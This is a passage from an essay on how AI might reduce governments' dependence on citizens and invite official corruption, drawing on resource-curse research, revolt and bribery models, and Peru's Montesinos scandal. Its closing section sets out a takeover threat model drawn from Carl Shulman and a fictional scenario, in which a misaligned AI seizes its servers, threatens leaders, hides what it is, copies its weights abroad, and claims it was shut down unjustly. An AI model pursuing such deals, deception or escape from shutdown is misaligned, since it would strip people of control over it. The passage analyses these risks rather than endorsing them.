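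Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980 and found that oil had held back democracy since then, even in tests with fixed effects. Haber and Menaldo were right that many oil states had become more democratic, but after 1980, states that produced little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on the year chosen for the change. With the change set at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points when it was set at 1984. Andersen and Ross also say that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

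A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries before and after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Democracy was spreading in much of the world during those decades, so the study also compared each country with the general trend among oil producers. Relative to that trend, democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 after 15 years. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while pro-democracy protests and competition in elections increased.

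This is fairly good evidence that oil money helps autocrats stay in power. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and considers that finding robust. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also accept it, although they see no consensus that a general political resource curse exists. An autocrat with a large income from AI would probably also be harder to remove. He would have less to fear from the decline that weakened other autocrats, because AI doesn't run out.

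### Norway had democracy before it had oil

Norway is the usual counterexample. Holden (2013), in *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway*, notes that its economy has grown much faster than most other industrial economies. The government saves much of its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway was a full democracy long before it discovered oil, which VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* identifies as the main difference between it and less fortunate oil states. It already had a capable civil service, working courts and a press that scrutinised government spending.

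Evidence from other countries suggests that Norway wasn't simply lucky. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 oil countries with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of countries that had followed a similar path until the oil shock but had no comparable shock themselves. On average, the oil countries ended up 8% less democratic than their blends. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. The study defines the shock as the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds become rarer, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a country first strikes oil.

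Bergougui and Murshed (2020) examined 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found apparent evidence of a resource curse when they ignored the democratic institutions each country already had. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll examine a newer case, Guyana, and find that its huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics in the way a resource curse would.

So a government that is already democratic when the money arrives has a good chance of staying democratic. That should reassure citizens of established democracies more than people living under autocrats. But Norway is a poor guide to a country that no longer needs its workers. Norwegians still did the country's work, paid most of its taxes and served in its army. Norway's fuel exports also equalled only about 13% of its economy in Ross's figures for 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's share. Even so, the historical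 study *Avoiding the resource curse?* concludes that Norway relies too much on oil and gas to be sure it has escaped the resource curse.

Autocracies with similar oil incomes can also treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear a revolt, as Oman's rulers had reason to. If they are right, the effect of AI on autocracies depends partly on whether people can still threaten to revolt.

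### When a revolt is worth the cost

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a well-known model of when elites share wealth and power. In a simple version, a country has total income *Y*, and a small elite receives a share *θ* (theta) of it. Everyone else, the citizens, receives the remainder, (1 − *θ*)*Y*.

A successful revolt takes the elite's income away, but it also does damage, because factories burn and investors flee. Let *μ* (mu) be the share of total income that the revolt destroys. The citizens then divide what is left, (1 − *μ*)*Y*. They gain from revolting if

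(1 − *μ*)*Y* > (1 − *θ*)*Y*

Dividing both sides by *Y* and rearranging gives

*θ* > *μ*

Citizens gain from a revolt when the elite's share is larger than the share the revolt would destroy. The elite can prevent a revolt by giving citizens at least (*θ* − *μ*)*Y*, which makes them at least as well off as they would be after one.

This version assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and that citizens lose everything if it fails. Revolting then makes them better off on average only if *p*(1 − *μ*) > 1 − *θ*. The table applies this condition to a country with an income of 100, using invented numbers.

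| Situation | Elite's share (*θ*) | Share destroyed (*μ*) | Chance of success (*p*) | Citizens' income now | Expected income from revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 50% | 100% | 60 | 50 | No |
| AI's owners take most income | 80% | 50% | 100% | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| The same, but revolt wrecks the AI economy | 80% | 85% | 100% | 20 | 15 | No |
| The same as the second case, but AI protects the regime | 80% | 50% | 10% | 20 | 5 | No |

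Before AI, citizens have too much to lose by revolting. When AI doubles the elite's share, a revolt would raise citizens' income from 20 to 50, so the elite has to give them at least 30 to prevent one. An AI boom on its own would therefore strengthen the citizens' position, because there would be more for them to seize.

In the last two rows, the elite no longer needs to share, although citizens are just as poor. A revolt might destroy more of an AI economy because much of its value could lie in model weights that the owners can delete or send abroad within hours. AI could also make a revolt less likely to succeed, by identifying its organisers early or by replacing soldiers who might have changed sides. With these shares, a revolt is worthwhile only if citizens have a better than 40% chance of winning (0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4).

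AI could instead reduce *μ*, the share destroyed in a revolt, which would make revolt more attractive. After many past revolutions, the managers and engineers fled and production collapsed. If AI systems ran the power stations and factories, a new government might keep them going without the old owners' help, provided it could get the passwords.

Acemoglu and Robinson also use their full model to explain why elites sometimes give people the vote instead of money. A crowd in the capital can force a king to promise lower taxes, but he can break his promise once everyone has gone home. The crowd knows this, so it may not accept the promise. Voting rights are more credible because they let citizens set taxes themselves later, when they are no longer ready to fight.

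Whether AI changes the economy or the security forces first could therefore matter a great deal. If AI makes its owners very rich while governments still rely on human police, citizens will have unusual bargaining power for a few years and could use it to secure lasting rights. If surveillance and policing change first, citizens may never get that chance. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive.

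The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Each citizen would prefer that someone else faced the police, so a revolt that benefits everyone may never start. The model also treats the elite as one group, although splits within it often decide whether a government falls. The size of the economy makes no difference to the result either. If AI tripled total income to 300, citizens with a 20% share would have 60, as before. The model predicts that they would still revolt because success would bring them 150, but real people whose living standards hadn't fallen would probably stay at home.

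### Could citizens keep their influence anyway?

Most people in democracies influence their government without threatening to revolt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that protection against most kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. The evidence on oil gives this some support, since established democracies have mostly withstood large windfalls.

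Kulveit and colleagues, who expect elections to stop deciding much, reply that a government that doesn't need people's cooperation risks less by ignoring or restricting their vote. The strength of this reply depends on why politicians obey election results today. Elections could survive the change if politicians obey out of habit and respect for the law. But if they obey because the army, the civil service and the public would refuse to follow a usurper, replacing soldiers and officials with AI removes much of the protection.

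Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that people can keep their influence without working. They pay relatively little tax on earnings and rarely serve in armies, but their votes clearly count for a lot, and few politicians dare to cut their benefits. Britain's "triple lock" normally raises the state pension each year by the highest of price rises, wage growth and 2.5%.

But pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, and those workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A finance minister who cut pensions would anger people whose taxes and labour the state needs. Pensioners also earned many of their benefits through decades of work and contributions. Their example shows that a large minority can prosper without working, but not that a whole population could.

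Citizens might also keep an income from capital by owning shares in AI companies, directly or through pension funds. This objection has some force because wide ownership reduces the elite's share in the model, and a state that taxed those shareholders would still be funded by its own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich this way, but still expect people's relative influence to shrink as AI systems make more of the economy's decisions and control more of its resources.

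Ownership is also very uneven. Someone who rents a flat and has no savings owns almost nothing that would replace a lost wage, and would need the state to redistribute some of the profits, for instance through a citizens' dividend. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the government for their income, whereas a government funded by taxes on work depends on its people. An official could easily threaten a protester's income. Shares are safer than payments, but they are still legal claims that courts must be willing to enforce against the state.

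Economists might object that AI isn't much like oil. A government can own an oilfield, and nobody can copy it. Several companies already sell similar AI models, so competition may push prices down until customers keep most of the benefit. A company that faces a heavy tax can also build its next data centre abroad. Andersen and Ross found no strong sign of an oil curse in the period when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments may never receive AI revenue comparable to Saudi Arabia's oil revenue.

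This makes it less likely that a government would grow rich on AI, at least outside a few countries. It is much less reassuring for workers. Cheap AI would replace a café's bookkeeper even if the company that sold it made no profit, and some of the gains would go to owners of land, energy and chips, which remain scarce. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to do very well. A country with none of these scarce resources could end up with neither wages nor AI profits to tax, leaving its government poor as well as less dependent on its people.

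The last objection is that AI could make citizens more powerful. Besides helping people write legal complaints, it could read every public contract, spot a minister's broken promise or help large numbers of strangers plan a strike. In the revolt model, this would raise the chance of success, perhaps back above the 40% that citizens needed. AI would also reduce people's reluctance to protest alone if it let them find out privately how many others were ready to join.

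Kulveit and colleagues don't think that making each AI system obey its user would be enough. Even if the assistants used by citizens, companies and the police all did what their users asked, the balance of power between those users would depend on who had the most computing power and the best models. Governments and large companies will usually have both. Citizens outnumber them, but can use that advantage only if their assistants keep working during a confrontation. If a government can order the provider to switch the assistants off or report what people ask, it could remove that advantage as soon as a strike begins.

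## When does it pay an official to sell out the public?

AI could leave governments less dependent on their citizens, but it is individual ministers, judges and clerks who take bribes and sign contracts. Each has a salary, a pension, a reputation and perhaps a conscience to weigh against a buyer's offer. Economists and political scientists have modelled that choice for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Their models let us work out which parts of the choice AI could change.

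### Cash for a few supporters or policy for many

Every leader needs some people's support to stay in office. Selectorate theory, which four political scientists set out at length in a 2003 book, explains much of what leaders do by how many supporters they need. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the *selectorate* as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support the leader must keep. This group might be a dozen generals in a military regime or millions of voters in a democracy.

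A leader with a large coalition can't afford to pay each member much, so she concentrates on policies that benefit everyone. A leader with a small coalition pays her supporters privately, with cash, contracts or jobs, and neglects the public. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk about the theory, adds that she only has to pay them enough that they wouldn't do better under a rival.

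Suppose a president has 50 units of money to spend. She can build a clean water system worth 2 units to every person in the country, or she can divide the money equally among the *W* members of her coalition. Her supporters prefer the money if

50/*W* > 2

which is true whenever *W* is below 25. With 10 supporters, each would get 5 units in cash, well above the 2 that the water is worth to them. With 100 supporters, each would get only half a unit, so the president builds the water system. In a country of a million people the water is worth 2 million units altogether, but a president with 10 supporters still doesn't build it.

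AI could push a country across that line. If the president depends on 40 army commanders, police chiefs and senior officials, cash would bring them only 1.25 units each, and they prefer the water. If AI systems let her manage without 30 of them, the remaining 10 would get 5 units each and prefer the cash. Citizens would then lose their water supply, even though their number and their need for water had not changed. AI could also make public goods better value. If the same 50 units paid for medical care worth 10 units to each person, coalition members would prefer cash only if there were fewer than five of them.

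The size of the selectorate matters too, because it affects how easily a leader can replace a supporter. If the coalition has 10 places and 1,000 people could fill them, a supporter who helps a rival into power has roughly a 1% chance (10 ÷ 1,000) of a lasting place in the new coalition. He will therefore stay loyal for a small reward, which leaves more for the leader. Software that could do his job would weaken his bargaining position in the same way.

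King Leopold II of Belgium relied on two different coalitions. At home he had to work with an elected parliament, while in the Congo he relied on a small armed force, the Force Publique, and used it to plunder the country. But colonial rule differed from Belgian government in much more than the number of his backers. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, makes a closer comparison, between districts of one country. Districts with small winning coalitions received more private rewards, such as maize vouchers, while those with larger coalitions had better access to health care and household electricity. The study also counted road building as a private reward, which is debatable, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith both helped create the theory. In 2008 critics faulted some of the theory's earlier statistical tests. Its creators accepted part of the criticism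 but maintained that coalition size predicts how leaders spend.

### The smallest bribe worth taking

An official who takes an outsider's money risks being caught and punished, which a president's loyal supporter usually doesn't. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued that paying officials well discourages corruption because they have more to lose if caught.

Let *b* be the bribe and *p* the chance that the official gets caught. Let *L* be what she then loses on top of the bribe: her future salary and pension, any fine, and whatever she would pay to avoid prison and disgrace. She keeps the bribe with probability 1 − *p*, and loses *L* with probability *p*. Taking it leaves her better off on average if

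(1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* > 0

Rearranging gives

*b* > *pL*/(1 − *p*)

With a 10% chance of getting caught and a loss of $2 million, the threshold is $200,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $222,000. An official who cared only about money would refuse anything less. The table applies the formula to some ways AI could change her position, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Chance of getting caught (*p*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Smallest bribe worth taking |
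|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | $2 million | $222,000 |
| AI helps investigators | 20% | $2 million | $500,000 |
| AI helps the buyer hide the payment | 2% | $2 million | $41,000 |
| The official expects her post to disappear soon | 10% | $200,000 | $22,000 |
| Her post will disappear, but AI helps investigators | 20% | $200,000 | $50,000 |

AI could raise or lower the chance of detection. An investigator's software could compare every contract with every bank transfer, but a buyer's software could split a payment into thousands of innocent-looking ones. Automation would also remove witnesses. If each person who knows about a corrupt deal has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 89% when ten people know and 36% when two do. If a ministry replaced eight of those ten people with software, betrayal would be much safer for the official, unless someone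 independent could inspect the software's records.

The amount an official loses if caught may change even more. A tax inspector with 15 years of salary ahead of her has a strong reason to stay honest. If she learns that AI will do her job from next year, she loses most of that reason. Economists call this a last-period problem, because people behave worse when they have no future in the job to protect. In the table, the threshold falls by nine-tenths. To bring it back to $222,000, investigators would have to raise the chance of catching her from 10% to about 53%.

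An official who leaves her job still has other things to lose, though. A court can imprison a retired inspector, and a government can cancel her pension. If AI destroys private jobs faster than public ones, a secure government job would be worth more, and officials would have more to lose than they do now. The danger is therefore greatest in offices where people expect to be replaced before everyone else but still control something valuable until then.

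AI could also raise what buyers are willing to pay. A contract that makes a national tax system dependent on one supplier might be worth billions of dollars, so a buyer could offer far more than any threshold in the table. An official who feared for her livelihood might also accept something other than money, such as a board seat, protection for her family or access to an AI system that the public can't use.

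Threats also lower the smallest bribe an official will accept. If she would lose an amount *R* by refusing, perhaps because her superiors would dismiss her, the smallest acceptable bribe falls to (*pL* − *R*)/(1 − *p*). In the first row of the table, a threat to take away $200,000 reduces it to zero. The formula is a poor guide to favours that break no law. If a company hires a minister two years after she signs its contract and nobody can prove a bargain, the chance of punishment is close to zero, and so is the smallest acceptable bribe.

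### How to buy a committee for five dollars

Important decisions usually belong to a group, such as a cabinet, a court or a parliament, but a group isn't necessarily more expensive to bribe than one person. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2007) proved that a buyer can bribe a group for almost nothing by promising serious money only to a member whose vote turns out to be decisive.

Suppose a five-member board is voting on whether to sign a bad contract, which needs three votes to pass. Each member would suffer a loss worth $100,000 if it passed, so all five intend to vote no. The supplier privately promises each member $1 for voting yes, plus another $100,000 if that vote decides the result. The table shows what a member gains or loses.

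| How the other four vote | If the member votes no | If the member votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one votes yes | Contract fails: $0 | Contract fails: +$1 |
| Two vote yes | Contract fails: $0 | Contract passes: −$100,000 + $100,001 = +$1 |
| Three or four vote yes | Contract passes: −$100,000 | Contract passes: −$99,999 |

In every row, the member is a dollar better off voting yes. All five therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the supplier owes them $5 in total. Together the members lose half a million dollars. A single official with the same stake as one member would have demanded at least $100,000. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help, because each member would still gain a dollar by breaking the agreement.

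The proof needs strong assumptions. The supplier must see how everyone voted, and the members must believe that it will pay. They must care about the result but not about how they themselves vote, and they must be unable to make binding deals with each other. Dal Bó drops the assumptions one at a time to find out what protects real committees.

If the supplier can offer only a fixed payment for a yes vote, it must fully compensate three members, which costs $300,000. The price is about the same if the ballot is secret and the supplier can reward members only for the overall result. Personal accountability also makes the vote more expensive to buy. Suppose that, whatever the result, voting yes leaves each member with a guilty conscience or angry constituents, and that this is as bad for them as losing $20,000. The supplier must then compensate four members for that harm, one more than a majority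 so that no single vote is decisive, and the price rises to $80,000.

Secret voting makes legislators less accountable, since constituents can't punish a vote they never see. Dal Bó thinks this explains why citizens vote in secret while most legislators vote in public. Political parties can also protect against capture if they can punish members who vote against the party. Requiring unanimity defeats the trick completely, because every yes vote is then decisive, but it also lets one stubborn or corrupt member block a good decision. A milder remedy is to let members vote secretly, after they have heard the offers, on whether to switch to unanimity. Dal Bó shows that the supplier then can't capture the decision for free, though it may still be able to buy it fairly cheaply.

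The result might help explain why some American interest groups appear to get so much from government for so little money. Dal Bó cites data in which certain groups received government benefits worth around 10,000 times what they had spent on politics. That ratio is not evidence that anyone promised money for decisive votes, and the groups might have received many of the benefits anyway. In practice, the hardest part of the scheme is probably explaining such a strange offer to each legislator without alarming anyone. An AI agent that could negotiate patiently and privately with hundreds of legislators would make that easier, but hundreds of people could then report the scheme.

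### What officials cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's national intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed officials and, unusually, kept records of it. He filmed himself handing over cash and made many recipients sign for it. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records and evidence from courts and Congress to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

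| Recipients | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Owners of the largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

The total for politicians is the cost of a majority in Congress. The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of the judges who reportedly took bribes. A member of Congress earned about $4,500 a month in 1995, plus the same amount for expenses. One congressman promised to support Fujimori's party for his five-year term in return for $20,000 a month, which would have come to $1.2 million if the regime had lasted.

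Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, 10 short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and another five to stay in their parties as informants. McMillan and Zoido calculate that he bought only 17 of the 69 opposition members and had two votes to spare. Because he could lose any one of them and keep his majority, none could demand a fortune. This fits the part of Dal Bó's argument about decisive votes, although Montesinos did have to pay his congressmen.

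Montesinos had to buy all the widely watched television channels, because one honest channel could expose everything. Each owner knew this and could bargain for more. McMillan and Zoido also think television was worth more to him because it told millions of Peruvians the same news at once, so that fewer of them would fear protesting alone. Owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars was less likely to sway them. If most people got their news from three or four AI assistants, the companies that ran them could bargain with a corrupt government much as Peru's broadcasters did.

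Many of Montesinos's bribes were jobs and favors rather than cash. A judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter. Army officers received promotions, and by 2000 Montesinos had filled all 17 of the top military posts, 13 of them with his old classmates from the military academy. He also relied on job insecurity. By 1997 the government had moved 73% of the judiciary to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them. A provisional judge who refused a bribe might lose her job, so she might accept a much smaller bribe than the simple formula suggests.

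### What firms bought after communism

Montesinos's records cover the prices one buyer paid in one country. To find out how common such deals are elsewhere, researchers have mostly had to question the people who might pay. The best-known attempt began with a 1999 survey of firms in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000) describes how trained interviewers met managers face to face, because postal surveys reminded people of communist bureaucracy and few would discuss bribery on the telephone.

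The survey's first results covered about 3,000 firms in 20 countries, and later ones nearly 4,000 in 22. Hellman and Kaufmann report in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* that most countries contributed only 125 to 150 firms. Managers reported whether private payments to officials had significantly affected their business by influencing parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties. The researchers called a firm a "captor" if it had itself used such payments to shape laws or rules.

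Firms that captured the state gained most where capture was common. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's submission to South Africa's official inquiry into state capture, reports that captor firms in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms there. They were also more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. In low-capture countries, captor firms had few advantages. Hellman and colleagues estimate, though, that growth across all firms was about ten percentage points lower over three years in economies with widespread capture.

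The firms that paid officials were often new and did so to make up for weak legal protection. Large, established firms with formal ties to the state could usually influence laws without paying anyone. Looking for betrayal only where a giant company hands over money could therefore miss it, because a firm on which the state already depends may never need to bribe anyone.

Managers may complain more in some countries than in others. The researchers tested for this by comparing managers' opinions of telephone services and exchange rates with independent measurements, and found little sign of national bias. But managers who are honest about telephone services may still lie about bribes. The link with growth is also hard to interpret, because fast-growing firms can better afford to buy laws. R4D reviews a study of Russian regions that counted the laws favouring particular firms instead of relying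 on managers' word. It also found that politically powerful firms gained, while capture hurt firms without such power.

R4D has since published an index of state capture in 172 countries from 1996 to 2022. R4D finds that capture is relatively more widespread than ordinary corruption in wealthy countries, partly because much capture is legal. The index combines 19 measures, including some of inequality and weak governance, so a country's score reflects conditions that make capture likely as well as capture itself. The index doesn't measure how many officials in a given country have sold out.

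The contrast between high-capture and low-capture countries suggests that corruption encourages more corruption. When few officials take bribes, a corrupt one has to fear honest police, judges and reporters. Each of them who starts taking bribes makes punishment less likely for the rest, which lowers the smallest bribe worth taking. Peru followed this pattern, with bribed judges helping to silence television stations and bribed stations protecting the judges. The same process can presumably run in reverse. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points.

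### Why many officials refuse

The formulas so far assume that an official weighs only the bribe against the risks of taking it. Many officials took the job to serve the public and would be ashamed to betray it even if nobody ever found out. This adds a moral cost, *m*, which raises the threshold to (*pL* + *m*)/(1 − *p*). For the official who began with a threshold of $222,000, a moral cost of $500,000 raises it to about $778,000, though some people would refuse any sum.

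Baruch Ivcher, who controlled Peru's second-largest channel, said he had turned down $19 million to let the government veto his news programmes. The government later stripped him of his citizenship, and with it the right to own the channel. The family behind the newspaper *El Comercio* also stayed independent, and McMillan and Zoido think its members may have valued their reputation too highly to sell. But none of these owners was a public official. Montesinos did not buy 52 opposition members of Congress, but he did not need them, so we can't tell how many would have refused.

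Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2014) ran a field experiment on vote-selling that provides some indirect evidence about duty. They invited voters to promise not to take money for their votes, and most agreed. In the election with the least at stake, the invitation reduced vote-selling by 10.9 percentage points. A promise can therefore change behaviour, but it worked better where the payments were smaller. The result may not carry over to ministers and judges, who differ from ordinary voters in many ways and could be offered enormous sums for an AI contract.

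Officials' sense of duty protects the public best when a corrupt decision needs many people's help. A buyer who needs only some officials can pick the least scrupulous, as Montesinos did in Congress, but one who needs all of a hundred inspectors must also win over the most scrupulous. If AI reduces those hundred inspectors to a single administrator, that protection depends on one person's character.

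Rivals are another obstacle to corrupt deals, because exposing a deal can make an opponent's career. In September 2000 the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera obtained a film of Montesinos giving another congressman $15,000 to change sides. Olivera played it at a press conference, even though Montesinos had paid two members of Olivera's party. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had never bought, showed the film repeatedly until the larger channels gave in and broadcast it too. The government fell, and about 1,600 people eventually faced criminal charges. Competition between buyers can also help, since in Dal Bó's model capture is no longer free once there is a second bidder. But rival bidders may stay away if bidding costs even a little.

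Finally, no court will enforce an illegal bargain. Montesinos's contract with one channel set a late-payment penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week, but the owners could hardly have sued him for it. He had to give people other reasons to keep their word. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so that anyone who betrayed him would lose the next one, and he often paid more than he had to. He also had films that proved everyone's guilt, including his own.

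Paying an official in instalments works only while each side still needs the other. An official who hands over lasting control of a tax system or an army for a promised reward has nothing left to withhold. The buyer, whether a company, a faction or an AI system, could then decide not to pay.

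## Would leaders strike deals with an AI outside human control?

An official who betrays their government has to worry about not receiving the promised reward, and that worry would be greatest if the other party were an AI system that nobody controlled. Nobody has yet reported a government negotiating with such a system, so the evidence consists of arguments, hypothetical scenarios and historical comparisons. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described how the bargaining might go in a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

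### Offers and threats

Shulman imagines a misaligned AI that has secretly taken control of the computers it runs on. It can plan and invent, but it owns almost nothing physical. People could still destroy its servers, which sit in a few large, easily identified buildings. It needs land, workers and computers of its own, all of which governments have. In exchange, the AI could offer its technical knowledge, which Shulman thinks might be worth as much as the planet.

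He expects countries that have fallen behind in AI to be the most willing to trade. If the United States and its allies led, the AI could approach an isolated state such as North Korea, or a great power such as China or Russia, and offer technology to help it catch up. In return, the government would provide workers and sites for robots and server farms under the AI's control. To overcome distrust, the AI could first provide something whose benefits the government could check immediately. It could also warn that another country would take the deal if this one refused.

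The AI could combine these offers with threats. It might threaten whole countries with devastating attacks and promise to spare those that cooperated. It could also threaten individual leaders, since it might know a president's secrets and movements if it had broken into enough computer systems. Shulman assumes that the AI would bargain better than the best human politicians and know much more about the other side, but not that it could persuade anyone to do anything.

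An AI that could safely wait would probably do better to stay hidden while people built robots and factories for it than to bargain openly. Shulman expects an AI to act sooner if it fears discovery or replacement by a newer model. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover by any route, including deals with governments, at one in four or one in five.

The value of the offer would also depend on how far ahead the AI was, because a government that can rent a nearly equal system from a company has little reason to deal with one outside human control. Cotra notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of each other, but that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

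### When each state fears the other's deal

Suppose an AI makes the same offer to two lagging states, A and B, that distrust each other. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A accepts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two neighbouring states both refuse a deal with the AI, they remain behind the leading powers but stay safe from each other and from the AI. If only one accepts, it gains enough wealth and weapons to dominate the other. If both accept, neither gains an advantage and both come to depend on the AI.

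A's leaders don't know what B will do, but accepting is better for A in either case. It raises A's result from 3 to 4 if B refuses, and from 0 to 1 if B accepts. B's leaders reason in the same way, so both states accept and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI can create it by making the offer to both states, and doesn't have to deceive either about the offer.

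Repeated dealings can change the answer. Suppose the AI renews its offer every year, and each state refuses for as long as the other does but accepts for ever once the other has accepted. Let *d* be the chance each year that there will be another round. A state that always refuses can expect 3/(1 − *d*) in total. One that accepts gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Refusing is at least as good if

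3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to

*d* ≥ 1/3

Both states can therefore rationally keep refusing if they expect at least a one in three chance of facing each other again on the same terms. Shulman similarly thinks that treaties to slow AI development are easier to sustain when each side can watch the other comply step by step. But if a deal could make one state overwhelmingly powerful within a year, *d* would be close to zero, and the prospect of future cooperation would give the states very little reason to refuse.

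Verification alone doesn't solve the problem in the table, because A gains by accepting even when it is certain that B has refused. Verification would be enough if leaders expected the AI to turn on its host, so that accepting alone was worth only 2. Each state would then prefer to refuse as long as the other did, and inspectors could confirm that the other had refused. Proof that the AI was hostile might therefore matter as much as the inspections. Shulman told Patel that such proof would make each government keener to cooperate and more confident that its rivals felt the same.

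Other countries could also agree to punish any state that accepted. In the table, a state always gets 1 point more by accepting than by refusing, so a joint threat works if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than 1. A penalty of 5 would be enough if inspectors caught more than one secret deal in five. Countries outside the pair would have to impose the penalty, since two states that had both accepted would be unlikely to punish each other. Threats from the AI would raise the penalty needed. If it could take 2 points from every state that refused, accepting would bring 3 points more than refusing, and the expected penalty would have to be greater than 3.

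### Why an AI's promise may not bind

An AI, like a king making promises to an angry crowd, might keep its word only while it needs the other side. The problem is worse with an AI because carrying out the deal makes it stronger. The host government could provide one server farm at a time and wait for results before providing the next. But once the AI controls robots that can build more robots, the government's only leverage might be the ability to switch it off, and that might also fail.

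Shulman thinks an AI's promise to treat people well is still "not totally unbelievable", because keeping it might take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. An AI that expected to run an economy a thousand times larger than today's could give people as much as the whole world now produces and keep 99.9% for itself. If it wanted something unrelated to people and had no particular wish to harm them, it might accept giving that up in return for their help.

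An AI is less tempted to break a deal if it has to give up little to keep it, but that doesn't give it a reason to keep its word. It would still be giving up something, even if only 0.1%, and surviving people might later try to switch it off or build a rival. A leader also has no reliable way to check whether the AI is honest, since a deceptive one would make the same promise.

Fear could make a leader accept a promise they doubt. Patel asked whether a government might prefer losing most of its people to giving up control for good. Shulman replied that the choice might be between certain death now and an offer that might be honest. A leader who believed this would see even a 5% chance that the AI was honest as better than certain death.

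A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Suppose a deal has a 50% chance of making a country richer, worth 4 points, and a 50% chance of ending in disaster, worth −10. On average the country loses 3 points, so it should refuse. But its president faces a coup with an 80% chance of success, which the AI's help would cut to 10%. Accepting would raise his chance of keeping power from 20% to 45%, even if the disaster would remove him too (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45). If he knows the risk to the country and accepts anyway, he has sold it out. He is like the tax inspector who accepts a smaller bribe when she expects to lose her post, but he can give away much more.

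### Would any government be so foolish?

Patel wondered what government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. He found it easier to imagine an AI hiding what it was, for example by posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent a server farm. Shulman agreed that one might hope for such good sense, but thought the AI would have many arguments. It could say that it meant people no harm, that it had never consented to its makers' control, and that a rival would take the deal if this government didn't.

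Patel himself offered an example of how badly shrewd people can misjudge an ally. For decades, Lyndon Johnson persuaded segregationist Southern politicians that he was on their side, and they helped him rise. As president, he did more for civil rights than almost anyone before him.

The objection is also weaker because an AI could find a host even if most governments refused. If it approached 30 governments and each had an independent 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is about 79%. However, one small host might not be enough. A poor country with few chips and little spare electricity could give the AI a refuge but not an industrial base, and its neighbours could still attack any large server farm they found.

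A government might also accept a deal in stages, none of which looks foolish at the time. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set mostly in 2027, the United States shuts down a misaligned AI called Agent-4. Agent-4 has already smuggled out copies of itself, and it puts its weights on the internet, where any government with enough computers can run it. It then writes to leaders in several dozen countries, claiming that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American power. It admits that they have reason to distrust it, but says they can watch everything it does and shut it down. It also tells leaders who seem open to temptation that it could help them personally.

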